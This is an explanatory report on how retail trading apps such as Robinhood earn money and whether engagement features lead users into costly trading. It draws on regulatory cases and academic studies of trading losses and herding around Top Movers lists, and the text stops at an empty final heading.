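# What trading apps show about AI optimised for engagement

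## How trading apps make money and what engagement means

A trading app lets members of the public buy and sell shares and other investments on their phones. The firm behind it, a retail broker, holds customers' money and securities, takes their orders and finds someone to trade on the other side. Brokers used to charge a commission on every order. Robinhood, a Californian company whose app launched in 2015, charged none, and its large American rivals dropped their commissions in 2019.

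Critics say that designers tune trading apps to make people trade more than is good for them. This is a form of engagement optimisation, which means changing a product, by hand or by algorithm, to raise measured use such as visits, time, messages or trades. Social networks do it too, and people now have the same worry about conversational AI (chatbots, assistants and companions), though AI companies earn their money differently. Trading is a good place to study the problem because much of any harm shows up as money missing from an account, whereas an evening wasted on a social network leaves no such record.

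### What a free trade earns the broker

When a Robinhood customer taps "buy", the broker usually sends the order to a trading firm such as Virtu or Citadel Securities. That firm sells at a slightly higher price than it buys and earns the difference. It pays the broker for a steady supply of orders from small customers, which is called payment for order flow.

Each order brings in very little. Robinhood's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) shows that in January 2026 Virtu took nearly half of the orders it covers in shares of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. Virtu paid an average of 61 cents per hundred shares for orders to trade at once at the going price. Another Robinhood subsidiary keeps a further fifth of the full payment, so the group received about 76 cents. At that rate, a customer who buys a hundred such shares and holds them for the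 year brings in 76 cents, while one who buys and sells the same hundred shares every week brings in about $79.

Customers can pay for this indirectly, through worse prices on their trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2020) found that Robinhood had charged trading firms unusually high amounts for its orders, and that customers got worse prices largely as a result. On larger orders, customers lost more this way than they would have paid a competitor in commission. The SEC also found that between 2015 and September 2018 Robinhood left the payments from trading firms out of some of its communications with customers, although they had been its largest source of revenue since launch.

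Trading in shares is now a small part of the business. The table shows Robinhood's revenue for July to September 2026, with percentages calculated from the amounts in EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026).

| Source of revenue | $ million | Share of net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 399 | 28% |
| Event contracts | 173 | 12% |
| Shares | 121 | 8% |
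| Cryptocurrency | 120 | 8% |
| Other transactions | 54 | 4% |
| All transactions | 867 | 61% |
| Interest, subscriptions and the rest | 557 | 39% |

An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a set date. An event contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Revenue from event contracts was more than six times what it had been a year earlier. One analyst quoted by EconoTimes thought the buyers were largely the same core of active traders.

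Robinhood's revenue mix was much the same for the whole of 2025. Transactions brought in $2.63 billion of its $4.47 billion revenue, or 59%, according to Reuters' *Robinhood FY 2025 Adjusted EBITDA jumps 76% to USD 2.52 billion*. Net interest brought in 34% and everything else 7%. Robinhood had 27 million funded customers at the end of the year, so it made roughly $170 in revenue per customer, about $100 of it from transactions.

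The interest comes from several sources, which give Robinhood different incentives to promote trading. Robinhood moves customers' idle cash to banks and keeps the difference between the interest the banks pay and the interest it passes on. That income doesn't depend on trades. It also lends customers money to buy securities, and earns most from this when they take bigger positions than they can afford in cash. It lends out securities too, which earned a net $190 million in 2025, up from $79 million in 2023, according to *Note 5* in its annual accounts. Subscriptions to Robinhood Gold, its paid tier, depend on customers staying rather than on how often they trade.

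So about three-fifths of revenue moves directly with trading, and some of the remainder moves with it indirectly. For example, in the third quarter of 2026, cryptocurrency trading volume on the Robinhood app fell 48% from a year earlier, and the company's cryptocurrency revenue fell 55%. This link creates an incentive to encourage trading, but it doesn't show how designers responded to that incentive. Trading also rises for reasons unrelated to the app. The Reuters story *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*, published by KSL, notes that tension in the Middle East spurred activity on brokerage platforms generally in the same quarter.

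### Engagement, and the products it leads to

Engagement is measured use, and for a broker the most important measures are log-ins, time in the app and trades. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day or a month. Retention can be high even when engagement is low. In Robinhood's *Form 10-K* for 2025, a funded customer is anyone who, in the past 45 days, had a balance above zero or completed a transaction, so someone who deposited $20 and forgot about it still counts. Robinhood treats a customer as lost, or "churned", only when the balance has dropped to zero or below and 45 days have passed without a transaction. By this definition, a broker could keep nearly all its customers while hardly any of them traded, and it would earn little from them in transaction revenue.

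Regulators use the term "digital engagement practices" for design features that draw investors into using a platform, such as notifications, lists of popular stocks and game elements. Gamification is a narrower term for using points, badges, leaderboards, confetti and similar features outside games. The international association of securities regulators, IOSCO (2025), acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of digital engagement practices. The European regulator's definition includes features that engage investors unintentionally, which matters because a designer can increase trading without meaning to.

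IOSCO is also less critical of these features than the public argument might suggest. It accepts that they can bring younger people into investing and teach them something, and that extra trading could make markets more liquid. It worries that the features encourage trades that are not in the investor's interest, steer people towards riskier products, and let brokers raise revenue at customers' expense. It admits that much of the concern rests on research in other areas, including casinos, lotteries, online courses and exercise programmes.

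How much a given amount of trading can cost customers depends on what they trade. Turnover is the value traded in a year as a proportion of the portfolio's value, so a customer with $10,000 who trades $25,000 worth of shares has a turnover of 250%. Turnover doesn't measure risk, which also depends on leverage. Leverage means trading with borrowed exposure, which multiplies gains and losses. If a customer has $1,000 of their own money behind a $5,000 position, a 10% fall in the price wipes out half of that money.

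Options give a similar effect without a loan. Suppose a share costs $50 and an option to buy it at $50 within a month costs $2. One contract generally covers a hundred shares, so it costs $200. If the share ends the month at $55, the contract is worth $500, a gain of 150% from a 10% rise in the share price. If the share ends at $50 or below, the buyer loses the whole $200. In Britain, Europe and Australia, many apps sell contracts for difference, or CFDs, which are usually leveraged bets with the broker on the change in an asset's price, and the customer never owns the asset. American rules bar ordinary investors from trading CFDs, which is one reason findings from one country's apps do not always apply to another's.

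### What it means to act against the user's interests

In the plainest sense, a feature leaves a user worse off if they end up with less money than they would have had without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the feature, so researchers often use the abnormal return, which is a return minus what the market gave, or what a standard pricing model predicts, over the same period. Frequent trading tends to do badly by this measure. But a person can knowingly pay for the fun of trading, as people pay for a season ticket, so a loss of wealth alone does not show that anything went wrong.

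A feature can also lead users to act against their own stated goals. Brokers commonly ask new customers about their aims and their tolerance for risk. A customer who says they are saving for a house and want little risk, but within a month is buying options that expire the same afternoon, has acted against that goal even if the options make money. These answers are an imperfect guide to people's goals, because people tick boxes carelessly and some tick whatever unlocks the product they want.

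Finally, the user might reject the choice on reflection. This comes closest to what people mean when they call an app manipulative, and it is the hardest to measure. Account records are not enough, so researchers have to ask people when they are calm, or see whether they switch the feature off when that is easy to do. The three meanings often coincide, but a study that measures one has not measured the others, and a good deal of loose argument about trading apps comes from treating them as the same.

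### A model of the two preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a small mathematical model to explain why a well-meaning company might still build something its users regret. The model is of media platforms, where a user consumes one item after another. The user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered, and the paper treats the considered set as what the user really wants.

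Four quantities describe the situation. Each item is worth v on average to the considered side of the user, for as long as that side is still interested. Each item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, an item appeals to impulse, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking about leaving. The probability p is called "moreishness", the quality that makes people keep eating potato chips.

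A visit then has two phases. While the considered side is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to stop but carries on for as long as impulse holds, which is p/(1 − p) further items on average, each costing W and giving nothing back. Write T for the length of the visit and S for the user's considered benefit. Their expected values are:

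E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away and both values are zero. Impulse lengthens the visit and reduces its benefit.

For example, suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no impulsive pull (p = 0), the user consumes five items and gains 5. At p = 0.5, the visit grows to six items and the gain shrinks to 4. At p = 5/6, the visit grows to ten items and the gain falls to zero. If p is any higher, the user quits. The platform observes only T, so it sees engagement double and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when p is the only thing the platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

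If p stays at zero and q rises to 0.9, the content holds the user's considered interest for longer. The visit is again ten items long, so the platform's data on visit length are the same in both cases, but the gain is 10. If content that prompts more impulsive use is also more valuable, some increase in p can also leave the user better off, although a further increase cancels the benefit.

Two differences matter when applying the model to a broker, with trades in place of items. The model's users can foresee how a visit will go on average, so they never return to a platform that makes them worse off. A new investor may have no idea what the next year of trading will cost, and could keep coming back at a loss. The model's platform also means well but cannot observe S. A broker can observe at least the financial part of S, because it records every customer's gains and losses, and it earns transaction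 revenue whichever way those go. Both differences make the trading case look worse than the one in the model. However, someone who enjoys the thrill of a trade might object that the model counts only considered preferences, and the mathematics cannot settle whether it should.

### Robinhood in 2020 and the Massachusetts case

The concern became public in 2020. In the first three months of that year, for each dollar in the average account, Robinhood's customers traded nine times as many shares as customers of E-Trade, an older online broker, and 40 times as many as Charles Schwab's. The research firm Alphacution calculated these figures for The New York Times, which published them that July. Dividing by account size explains some of the gap, because buying a few cheap shares counts as much more trading per dollar in a small account than in a Schwab account that holds someone's retirement savings.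 The median Robinhood account held about $240, according to figures from the later Massachusetts case in GRIP's *Robinhood settles with Mass. regulator over its ‘gamification’ features*, and about half of the customers were first-time investors.

On 16 December 2020 the top securities regulator in Massachusetts, William Galvin, filed a complaint against Robinhood. He accused it of using aggressive tactics to attract inexperienced investors and gamification to "encourage and entice continuous and repetitive use" of the app (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Fines Robinhood $65M for Misleading Investors, Best Execution Failures*, 2020). One of his examples was the confetti the app showed when a customer traded. Robinhood denied the allegations and sued to block the case. It lost in the state's highest court in 2023 and settled in January 2024 for $7.5 million, which also covered a 2021 data breach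 (Insurance Journal, 2024).

By then Robinhood had dropped many of the features. These included the confetti, a digital scratch-off ticket that revealed free stock, a waitlist on which customers could tap, and notifications that linked to lists of the most popular and fastest-moving stocks (Atwood, 2024). According to the settlement documents, at least 25 people who reported no investment experience made 15 or more trades a day, and some inexperienced customers averaged between 58 and 92 trades a day. These are extreme cases among millions of accounts, and they would exist on almost any platform that made trading free.

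Robinhood's response to the settlement was that the order did not find that its engagement practices broke the rules, or that they "negatively influenced customer behavior", according to the statement in InvestmentNews. That is a lawyer's point, but a fair one. The features existed and some novices traded heavily, and neither fact establishes that the features made them do it or left them worse off. To get from confetti to harm takes three claims, each with its own evidence:

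1. The feature raises activity. People trade more, or differently, than they would without it.
2. The activity harms the user, in one of the senses above.
3. The feature causes the harm. Users who have it end up worse off than the same users would have been without it.

The causal claim does not necessarily follow from the other two. Active traders may do badly mainly because of self-selection, in which people who like to gamble pick apps that make it easy and would have lost the money somewhere else. Or the extra trades that a notification prompts may be small purchases of a cheap index fund by people who would otherwise have left the money in cash, in which case users gain. A feature can also hurt customers without increasing the number of trades, for example by moving them from shares into options. The clearest evidence would come from giving a feature to a random subset of customers and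 comparing what was in their accounts a year later with what was in everyone else's.

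## What frequent trading costs ordinary investors

The idea that frequent trading harms investors is much older than trading apps. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year on its shares after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. The 20% of households that traded most earned 11.4%.

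Over six years, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 at the market's rate of return and to about $19,100 at the rate earned by the most active households. Those households still made money because share prices were rising fast, so many of them may never have noticed how much trading had cost them.

Frequent traders weren't especially bad at picking shares. Before costs, they earned nearly the same as infrequent traders, according to the paper's introduction, which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Individual investors are overconfident, trade too much, and are anti-momentum*. After costs, the infrequent traders earned 18.5%, slightly more than the market. On the average trade above $1,000, buying and later selling shares cost 3% in commission and 1% in the spread between the dealer's buying and selling prices. The most active households paid these costs repeatedly because they had an average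 turnover of more than 250% a year.

A simple comparison with the market understates the gap. The households leaned towards small companies, which did better than large ones in those years, so they should have beaten the market. After an adjustment for this, the most active fifth fell short by 10.3% a year and households in general by 3.7%, as LeCompte reports in *The Lure of Trading?*

### Adding up the cost

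The yearly cost of trading, as a share of the portfolio, is

cost = T × c + L

where T is turnover, c is the cost of a round trip (buying something and selling it again) and L is whatever the investor loses through bad choices and bad timing. T counts a purchase and the matching sale once. Anyone who adds up purchases and sales separately should halve the total first.

The formula roughly fits the American households. The average household had a turnover of 75% a year and paid 4% for a round trip, so the formula gives an annual loss of 3%. The actual gap between its returns before and after costs was 2.3 percentage points. For the most active households, the formula gives 10%, while the actual gap was about 7 points. The formula probably overestimates the loss because 4% is an average over trades, and large trades tend to cost less per dollar than small ones.

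Suppose a customer with $10,000 replaces the whole portfolio two and a half times a year and makes choices that leave them 1% behind the market. At 1990s prices, they would lose $1,000 to trading costs and $100 to bad choices, or 11% of the portfolio in all. With no commission and a spread of only 0.1%, trading costs would fall to $25 and the total to $125. To lose $1,000 in spreads, this customer would have to replace the whole portfolio 100 times a year, or about every two and a half trading days. Bad choices would then probably cost more than $100, because small losses on each choice add up as the customer makes more of them.

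*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999. Trading reduced individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, and their losses came to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Transaction taxes made up 34% of the losses and commissions 32%, so together they accounted for about 2.5 of the 3.8 points. Another 27% came from trading the wrong shares and 7% from being in or out of the market at the wrong time. Almost all the losses on the trades themselves came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade at once. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from their trading.

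### Day traders and experience

Day traders buy and sell within the same day, so their turnover is very high. In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019) followed everyone who started day trading in Brazil's share futures market between 2013 and 2015. A future is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Traders put down only a small deposit, which gives them leverage. Of those who traded for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage. In another version of the paper, Chague and colleagues found that 0.4% earned more than a bank teller, who made $54 a day. The most successful trader averaged $310 a day, with a typical daily swing of $2,560.

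Finance Magnates compared two groups from this research. About 30% of those who traded for a single day made a profit, against 3% of those who traded for more than 300 days. Repetition alone can produce this kind of fall, even if people don't get worse with practice. Suppose a trader loses, on average, one-tenth of a typical daily swing each day. If the days are independent and the results follow a bell curve, the chance of being ahead after n days is Φ(−0.1√n), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That is 46% after one day and about 4% after 300, with no change in skill. The share of people who lose money therefore depends heavily on how long the researcher watches them, and it doesn't measure how much they lose.

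There is little sign that practice helps either. In a study of day traders in Taiwan's futures market, Kuo and Lin found that more experienced traders traded more aggressively but had not gained the skill to reduce their losses.

### Cheaper trades in Taiwan

Free trading cuts c, but customers don't necessarily end up with more money, because they may trade more and take less care over each trade. Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin tested this in a November 2025 working paper, which Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) summarises. In April 2017 Taiwan halved its tax on day trades from 0.3% to 0.15%. Chen and Lin followed about 14,000 accounts at one large broker, all held by people who had day traded at least once in the previous year.

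If these investors had traded as before, the tax saving would have raised the average portfolio's return by more than 1%. Instead, returns fell by 0.8%. Day trading rose by 30%. Other trading didn't qualify for the lower tax, and it changed much less in the same accounts. Day trading rose by 45% in the smallest accounts, whose owners typically lost money on each trade, and by 22% in the largest. Less sophisticated investors' losses rose from about 6% of their portfolios a year to about 9% after the tax cut.

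Going from 6% to 9% is an increase of half, close to the 45% increase in trading. If the two figures describe roughly the same people, they were losing about as much per dollar traded as before even though the tax had fallen, so their trades must have got worse by about the amount they saved in tax. Chen and Lin found signs of carelessness among day traders generally, who placed more orders at round-number prices, left more open orders unattended, and concentrated on shares that had been busy overnight. *Essays in Financial Economics* (2026), the University of Chicago dissertation that includes the study, suggests that costs had imposed some discipline. Investors with large holdings, however, came out ahead.

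This is better evidence than a comparison between active and passive investors, since it covers the same accounts before and after a change in price. But the data end about six months after the change, everyone in the sample had already tried day trading, and a lower tax isn't the same as a free app. Taiwan's government had reasons to like the result, since Chen and Lin found that the market became more liquid, and the tax cut was originally meant to increase trading volume. According to Liberty Times (2025), legislators have extended the lower rate to 2027.

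### Options, where free trades are still expensive

Trading shares in large American companies is now so cheap that even frequent trading costs little. A customer who loses a lot on these shares must therefore lose it through poor investment choices, such as buying whatever everyone else on the app is buying. Frequent trading in these shares is less closely linked to losses than it was in the 1990s. Options can still be expensive to trade, because the spread between the buying and selling prices can be very wide even when the broker charges no commission.

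*Losing is Optional* (De Silva, So and Smith, 2023) uses records from two exchanges that handled about a quarter of American options trading between 2010 and early 2021. The records separate ordinary customers from professionals and market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell. Ordinary customers bought heavily just before companies announced their earnings, and they lost 5–9% of the money they put into options around those dates. They lost 10–14% around announcements that were expected to move the share price unusually far. De Silva and colleagues estimate the total loss at about $3 billion, most of which went to market makers.

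Part of the loss came from overpaying for the chance of a big move. For example, suppose a share costs $100, and options to buy and to sell it at that price cost $10 together. If the share is 7% higher or lower when the options expire, the pair is worth $7. An investor who bought both loses 30%, despite correctly expecting a big move.

Customers lost more to the spread, which cost them an average of 9% of their investment around the announcements with the largest expected moves, even assuming they held every option until it expired and so paid only half the spread. They were also slow to sell after the announcement, while their options continued to lose value. De Silva and colleagues cite a finding by Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya that options market makers, the firms on the other side of such trades, appear to profit substantially from retail orders. Market makers can share some of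 that profit with brokers through payment for order flow.

These results cover the days around earnings announcements, when losses are unusually high. De Silva and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which retail investors lost an average of 1.81% a month on options, which would still add up to roughly 20% over a year.

### Nearly eight million traders in India

The newest large set of figures comes from India, where mobile apps, low costs and options that expire within a week helped bring millions of people into derivatives (futures and options). *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, by Patankar and Rath (2026) of SEBI, the Indian markets regulator, covers 7.9 million people, about 90% of the individuals who traded share derivatives in the year to March 2026. After costs, 87.7% of them lost money. As a group, the 7.9 million lost ₹917 billion,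 an average of ₹117,000 each, and options produced about nine-tenths of the losses.

India's individual traders as a whole lost ₹722 billion on derivatives even before costs, while firms trading with their own money made ₹445 billion, so costs alone don't explain the losses. A falling market doesn't explain them either, because individuals lost ₹189 billion on options between April and June 2025, when the main share index rose by about 9%.

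The table groups the traders by turnover, which here means the total value they traded in the year. The last two columns come from dividing Patankar and Rath's average loss by average turnover and by the average value of the traders' shares and share funds.

| Value traded in the year | Traders (million) | Lost money | Average loss | Loss per ₹100 traded | Loss relative to shares owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
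| Under ₹100,000 | 2.5 | 86.4% | ₹2,695 | ₹11.03 | 1% |
| ₹100,000 to ₹10 million | 3.9 | 87.8% | ₹40,019 | ₹1.84 | 11% |
| Over ₹10 million | 1.6 | 89.7% | ₹487,499 | ₹0.39 | 26% |

People who traded more lost far more money, both in total and relative to the shares they owned. Per rupee traded, however, the heaviest traders lost the least, although Patankar and Rath describe their losses as disproportionately large. Their loss per rupee was lower partly because of how SEBI measures turnover. It counts a future at the full value of the contract but an option only at the price the buyer pays, so people who use futures appear to trade more.

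Experience made almost no difference to the chance of losing. In the year to March 2026, 87.8% of new traders and 87.7% of returning ones lost money. Among people who had lost money two years in a row and kept trading, about 90% lost again, according to Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*.

### Are active traders just different people?

Patankar and Rath say their figures don't establish cause and effect, and self-selection could explain part of the pattern. In the Indian figures, some 90% of traders with less than ₹100,000 in shares lost money on derivatives, compared with 63% of those with the largest shareholdings. Some of the wealthier group may also have used derivatives to insure their shares, so a loss on an option could accompany a gain on the shares. Most traders can't have been doing this, because about 35% of those who traded over the two years to March 2026 had no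 shares at the end of the period, and another 37% had less than ₹50,000 worth.

How much this objection matters depends on which part of the formula produces the loss. Everyone who makes a trade pays its costs, whatever their character. Barber and Odean found that active and inactive households did about equally well before costs, so a difference in skill can't explain most of the gap between them. The objection applies more to L, which depends on who is trading. In Taiwan, the owners of small accounts were already losing on their trades before the tax fell. But Chen and Lin's result concerns a change within the same accounts, so a fixed difference between reckless and careful people can't explain it.

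None of these studies can show what investors would otherwise have done with the money. Someone who stops trading options might buy an index fund, leave the cash in the bank or bet it on football, and the harm from trading is smaller if the alternative is another losing bet.

### Paying for the fun of it

For a good number of traders, the loss is probably the price of a pastime they enjoy. In India, more than a third of all traders lost ₹10,000 or less in the year to March 2026, which many of them might consider a fair price for a hobby.

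The fifth of traders who each lost more than ₹100,000 accounted for 90% of the losses. Among those who declared an income below ₹500,000, the average loss was about ₹103,000, or at least a fifth of a year's income. Income figures exist for only 55% of the traders, and people don't always declare their income accurately.

People who knowingly pay to trade for entertainment should have some idea of how much they lose. LeCompte's *What Makes Day Traders Give Up?* describes a 2023 paper by Chague and three colleagues on 39,744 Brazilian day traders. Their decisions to quit were related to whether their last day had gone well and how often they had won in the past, but the total amount they had lost made no clear difference. They seem not to have been keeping track of their losses, although frequent wins may also be what thrill-seekers enjoy.

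In the American options data, attention seems to explain customers' purchases better than a taste for long shots. De Silva and colleagues found that before the most volatile announcements, customers mostly bought options with a set price close to the current share price, and were as likely to choose long-dated options as short-dated ones. This pattern was strongest for companies in the news. Customers who mainly wanted the excitement of a lottery ticket should have bought cheap options that expire soon and pay off only after a large move.

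Some people trade because they want an income. Chague and colleagues wrote their paper in response to course providers who told Brazilians they could make a living from day trading. Someone who pays for such a course and then loses money for a year has not gained the income they wanted.

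## Lists of fast-moving stocks, herding and the losses that follow

An app can lead people into poor investment choices through the stocks it shows them. Robinhood's app had a Top Movers list of the 20 stocks whose prices had changed by the largest percentage since the previous day's close, whether they had risen or fallen.

*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined what Robinhood's users bought between May 2018 and August 2020, and what happened to prices afterwards. Users tended to crowd into the same eye-catching stocks on the same day. Over the next 20 trading days, the stocks with the biggest rushes did 4.7% worse than the market on average. The more detailed figures below come from the July 2021 draft, which gives the same 4.7% figure. In the draft, the researchers wrote that the app's features could partly explain the buying, and in the published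 abstract that the features did.

### Attention-induced trading

Investors can't compare all of the thousands of stocks they could buy, so many buy one they noticed because it was in the news, its price jumped or an app put it on a list. Economists call this attention-induced trading. Attention should affect selling less, because people mostly sell stocks they already own, and in 2020 the average Robinhood user owned about three.

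When thousands of small investors notice the same stock on the same morning, their orders can push its price too high. The price falls back once the rush is over, and the people who bought late lose money.

Barber and colleagues expected Robinhood's users to be especially prone to herding. Many were first-time investors who had had little time to develop their own rules for choosing stocks. The app also gave them less information. It offered five charting indicators, while TD Ameritrade, an older online broker, offered 489. People who see the same few facts and the same short lists are more likely to buy the same stocks.

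### How the researchers identified herding

From May 2018, a website called Robintrack checked Robinhood's systems about once an hour and copied the number of users who owned each stock. On the afternoon of 3 August 2020, 645,535 users owned Apple. Robinhood stopped publishing the numbers later that month. The counts don't measure how much of a stock each user owned, so a user with $5 of Apple counts as much as one with $50,000, and a user who doubles a holding doesn't change the count.

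A herding episode is a day on which the number of users who own a given stock jumps sharply. For each day, Barber and colleagues took the stocks that had started with at least 100 owners and had gained more. They divided the number of owners shortly before the close by the number a day earlier, and kept the 0.5% of stocks with the highest ratios. This produced 4,884 episodes, or about nine per trading day. Because they kept the same fraction every day, even quiet days have herding episodes, so the total doesn't measure how common herding was.

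In the median episode, the number of owners rose by 56%. The median company was worth $375 million, which is small for a listed American company. On average, the stock's price rose 14% on the day, with most of that rise already in place when the market opened. In about a third of episodes, however, the price fell sharply.

A stock that had been among the 20 biggest movers was about 5 percentage points more likely to have a herding episode the next day, compared with a chance of roughly 0.1% for any given stock. On its own, this is poor evidence of the list's effect, because a stock that moves 30% in a day also gets into the newspapers and onto Reddit, where many Robinhood users swapped tips. The researchers allowed for news coverage and Google searches, but couldn't allow for everything people might have read.

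### Robinhood's users and everyone else

On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying by Robinhood's users. Among all American retail investors, the top ten accounted for 24%. The second figure includes Robinhood's users, so the gap between them and other retail investors was probably wider.

This fits the attention theory only loosely. Robinhood users' selling was also more concentrated, with 25% in ten stocks against 14% for retail investors generally, and that gap is as large as the one for buying. One explanation is that people who rush into a stock together also leave together. About half of the days on which a stock lost an unusual share of its owners came within five trading days of a herding episode. Another explanation is that Robinhood users owned a narrower range of stocks.

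Robinhood's outages in 2020 gave the researchers a better comparison. Its systems failed for almost the whole trading day on 2 March, and shorter outages followed on 3 March and 18 June. Customers of other brokers could still trade, so any sudden fall in retail investors' share of trading should reflect the absence of Robinhood's customers. Researchers have since used ChatGPT outages in the same way. The table shows how far that share of trading fell in three groups of stocks. The "high-attention" stocks are the 50 that looked most likely to have a herding episode, based on their recent price moves, trading volume, changes in ownership, searches and news coverage.

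| Stocks | Usual retail share of trades, early 2020 | Fall on 2 March (points) | Fall on 3 March (points) | Fall on 18 June (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 most popular on Robinhood | 14.6% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 50 high-attention | 17.7% | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.8 |

On 2 March, retail trading fell 28% below its usual level in high-attention stocks and only 6% in stocks generally. That day ranked only 12th by volume among the 21 trading days around it, which makes it less likely that heavy trading caused the outage and distorted the comparison. The June outage is weaker evidence, because high-attention stocks lost barely more retail trading than other stocks did. The result therefore depends mainly on two consecutive days in March.

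The outages show that Robinhood's customers were unusually keen on eye-catching stocks, but not why. A broker with a plain app would produce the same pattern if it attracted the same people.

### Buying the fallers as well as the risers

To separate the app's effect from its users' own tendencies, Barber and colleagues used a distinctive feature of Top Movers, which lists the day's risers and fallers together. Most financial websites list them separately and give the risers more prominence. People also search Google for "top gainers today" more than twice as often as for "top losers today". If the mixed list was directing users' attention, Robinhood's users should have bought the fallers about as readily as the risers, while other investors favoured the risers.

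Among the 20 stocks with the biggest overnight price changes, retail investors in general bought far fewer of those that had fallen than of those that had risen. A faller attracted between 140 and 265 fewer net purchases than a riser at the same rank, with the widest gap at the top of the ranking. On Robinhood, the fallers gained slightly more new owners than the risers. When the researchers ranked stocks by the whole day's price change instead, Robinhood's users bought both about equally.

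But Robinhood may simply have attracted more people who like to buy a stock after it has dropped. Hourly data give this explanation some support. Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu (2025), in *Examining High-Frequency Patterns in Robinhood Users' Trading Behavior*, found that users reacted more strongly to extreme falls than to extreme rises, especially straight after the price moved, and that daily data understate the difference. A list that shows rising and falling stocks equally prominently wouldn't by itself make users prefer the falling ones, so some users were probably looking for bargains.

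### The $300 million cutoff

Robinhood put a company on Top Movers only if its shares were worth more than $300 million in total. Investors have no obvious reason to treat a company worth $310 million differently from one worth $290 million. If their share prices have moved by the same amount, the two should attract similar numbers of buyers unless the list affects what people buy. Comparing cases on either side of an arbitrary line like this is called a regression discontinuity design.

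The researchers took companies worth $300–350 million that ranked among the 20 biggest movers. They matched each with a company worth $250–300 million whose price had moved by a similar amount overnight. They then estimated

N = a + b × L + f(M) + error

where N is the number of owners a stock gained during the trading day. L is 1 for a company above the cutoff and 0 for one below it. M is the company's value, and f(M) is a line or curve that lets buying vary smoothly with that value. The jump at the cutoff is b.

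Fitting a straight line on each side of the cutoff gave an estimated jump of 96 owners (95% confidence interval about 18 to 173). More flexible curves gave 116 and 247. Including companies further from the cutoff gave estimates from 49 to 175. Nine of the twelve estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. The list probably attracted buyers, but it's hard to say how many.

As a placebo test, Barber and colleagues repeated the exercise at $250 million, where the list's rules don't change. The three estimates were 58, −11 and −111, none statistically different from zero. These results are reassuring but imprecise. The confidence interval around the first estimate runs from about −27 to 143, so the test could easily have missed a false jump of 96. They also checked the size of the price moves and found no jump at $300 million.

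The researchers had no copies of the lists, so they inferred from overnight price changes which stocks had probably appeared on them. Mistakes in this inference would tend to make the measured jump too small, because some stocks in the "listed" group would never have been on the list.

The cutoff test is the best evidence in the paper that the app itself changed what people bought. It doesn't show that the list made them trade more overall, since someone who bought a listed stock might otherwise have bought a different one that day.

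### What happened to the prices

The researchers measured each stock's abnormal return after an episode by compounding its daily returns and subtracting the market's compounded return:

abnormal return = (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r₂₀) − (1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)…(1 + m₂₀)

Here r is the stock's daily return and m is the market's. The average was −1.2% after one day, −3.5% after five and −4.7% after 20, with little unusual movement after that. About 65% of the stocks trailed the market over the 20 days.

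On average, the stocks kept most of their earlier gains. In a flat market, a stock that matched the averages would have risen from $100 to about $122 in the 11 trading days ending with the herding day, then slipped to about $116. People who owned it before the rise would still have been up about $16 a share, but those who bought at $122 would have lost about $6.

Bigger rushes came before bigger falls, as this table of Barber and colleagues' results shows.

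| Increase in owners in one day | Episodes | Average abnormal return over the next 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | Over 20,000 | −1.8% |
| Top 0.5% of that day's increases | 4,884 | −4.7% |
| At least 50%, with at least 1,000 new owners | About 900 | −8.5% |
| At least 750% | 45 | −19.6% |

The biggest rushes tended to involve smaller companies, whose shares are more volatile, but the pattern held when the researchers excluded companies worth more than $1 billion. The last row is based on only 45 episodes, so its exact size is uncertain.

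Small companies account for the whole effect. Over the five days after a herding episode, stocks in companies worth less than $1 billion lost about 4%, while those in larger companies, such as Apple or Ford, showed no detectable loss. More than a quarter of the episodes involved these larger companies. Losses were also smaller for stocks priced above $5 a share, which made up over half of the episodes and lost only about 0.8% over five days.

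Stocks that jump often fall back a little whoever buys them, but allowing for this reduced the five-day loss only from 2.9% to 2.6%. The five-day loss was still between 1.5% and 2.3% after episodes in which the stock had dropped overnight, when an ordinary rebound would have pushed prices up. The spread between buying and selling prices accounted for little of the loss, which was nearly as large when the researchers used the midpoint between the two.

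Other traders seem to have noticed the pattern. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. On herding days, short selling was far above its recent average, even after the researchers allowed for news and the day's price change. Robinhood was publishing the ownership counts at the time, so professionals could see which stocks its customers were rushing into and short those stocks.

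### What users lost

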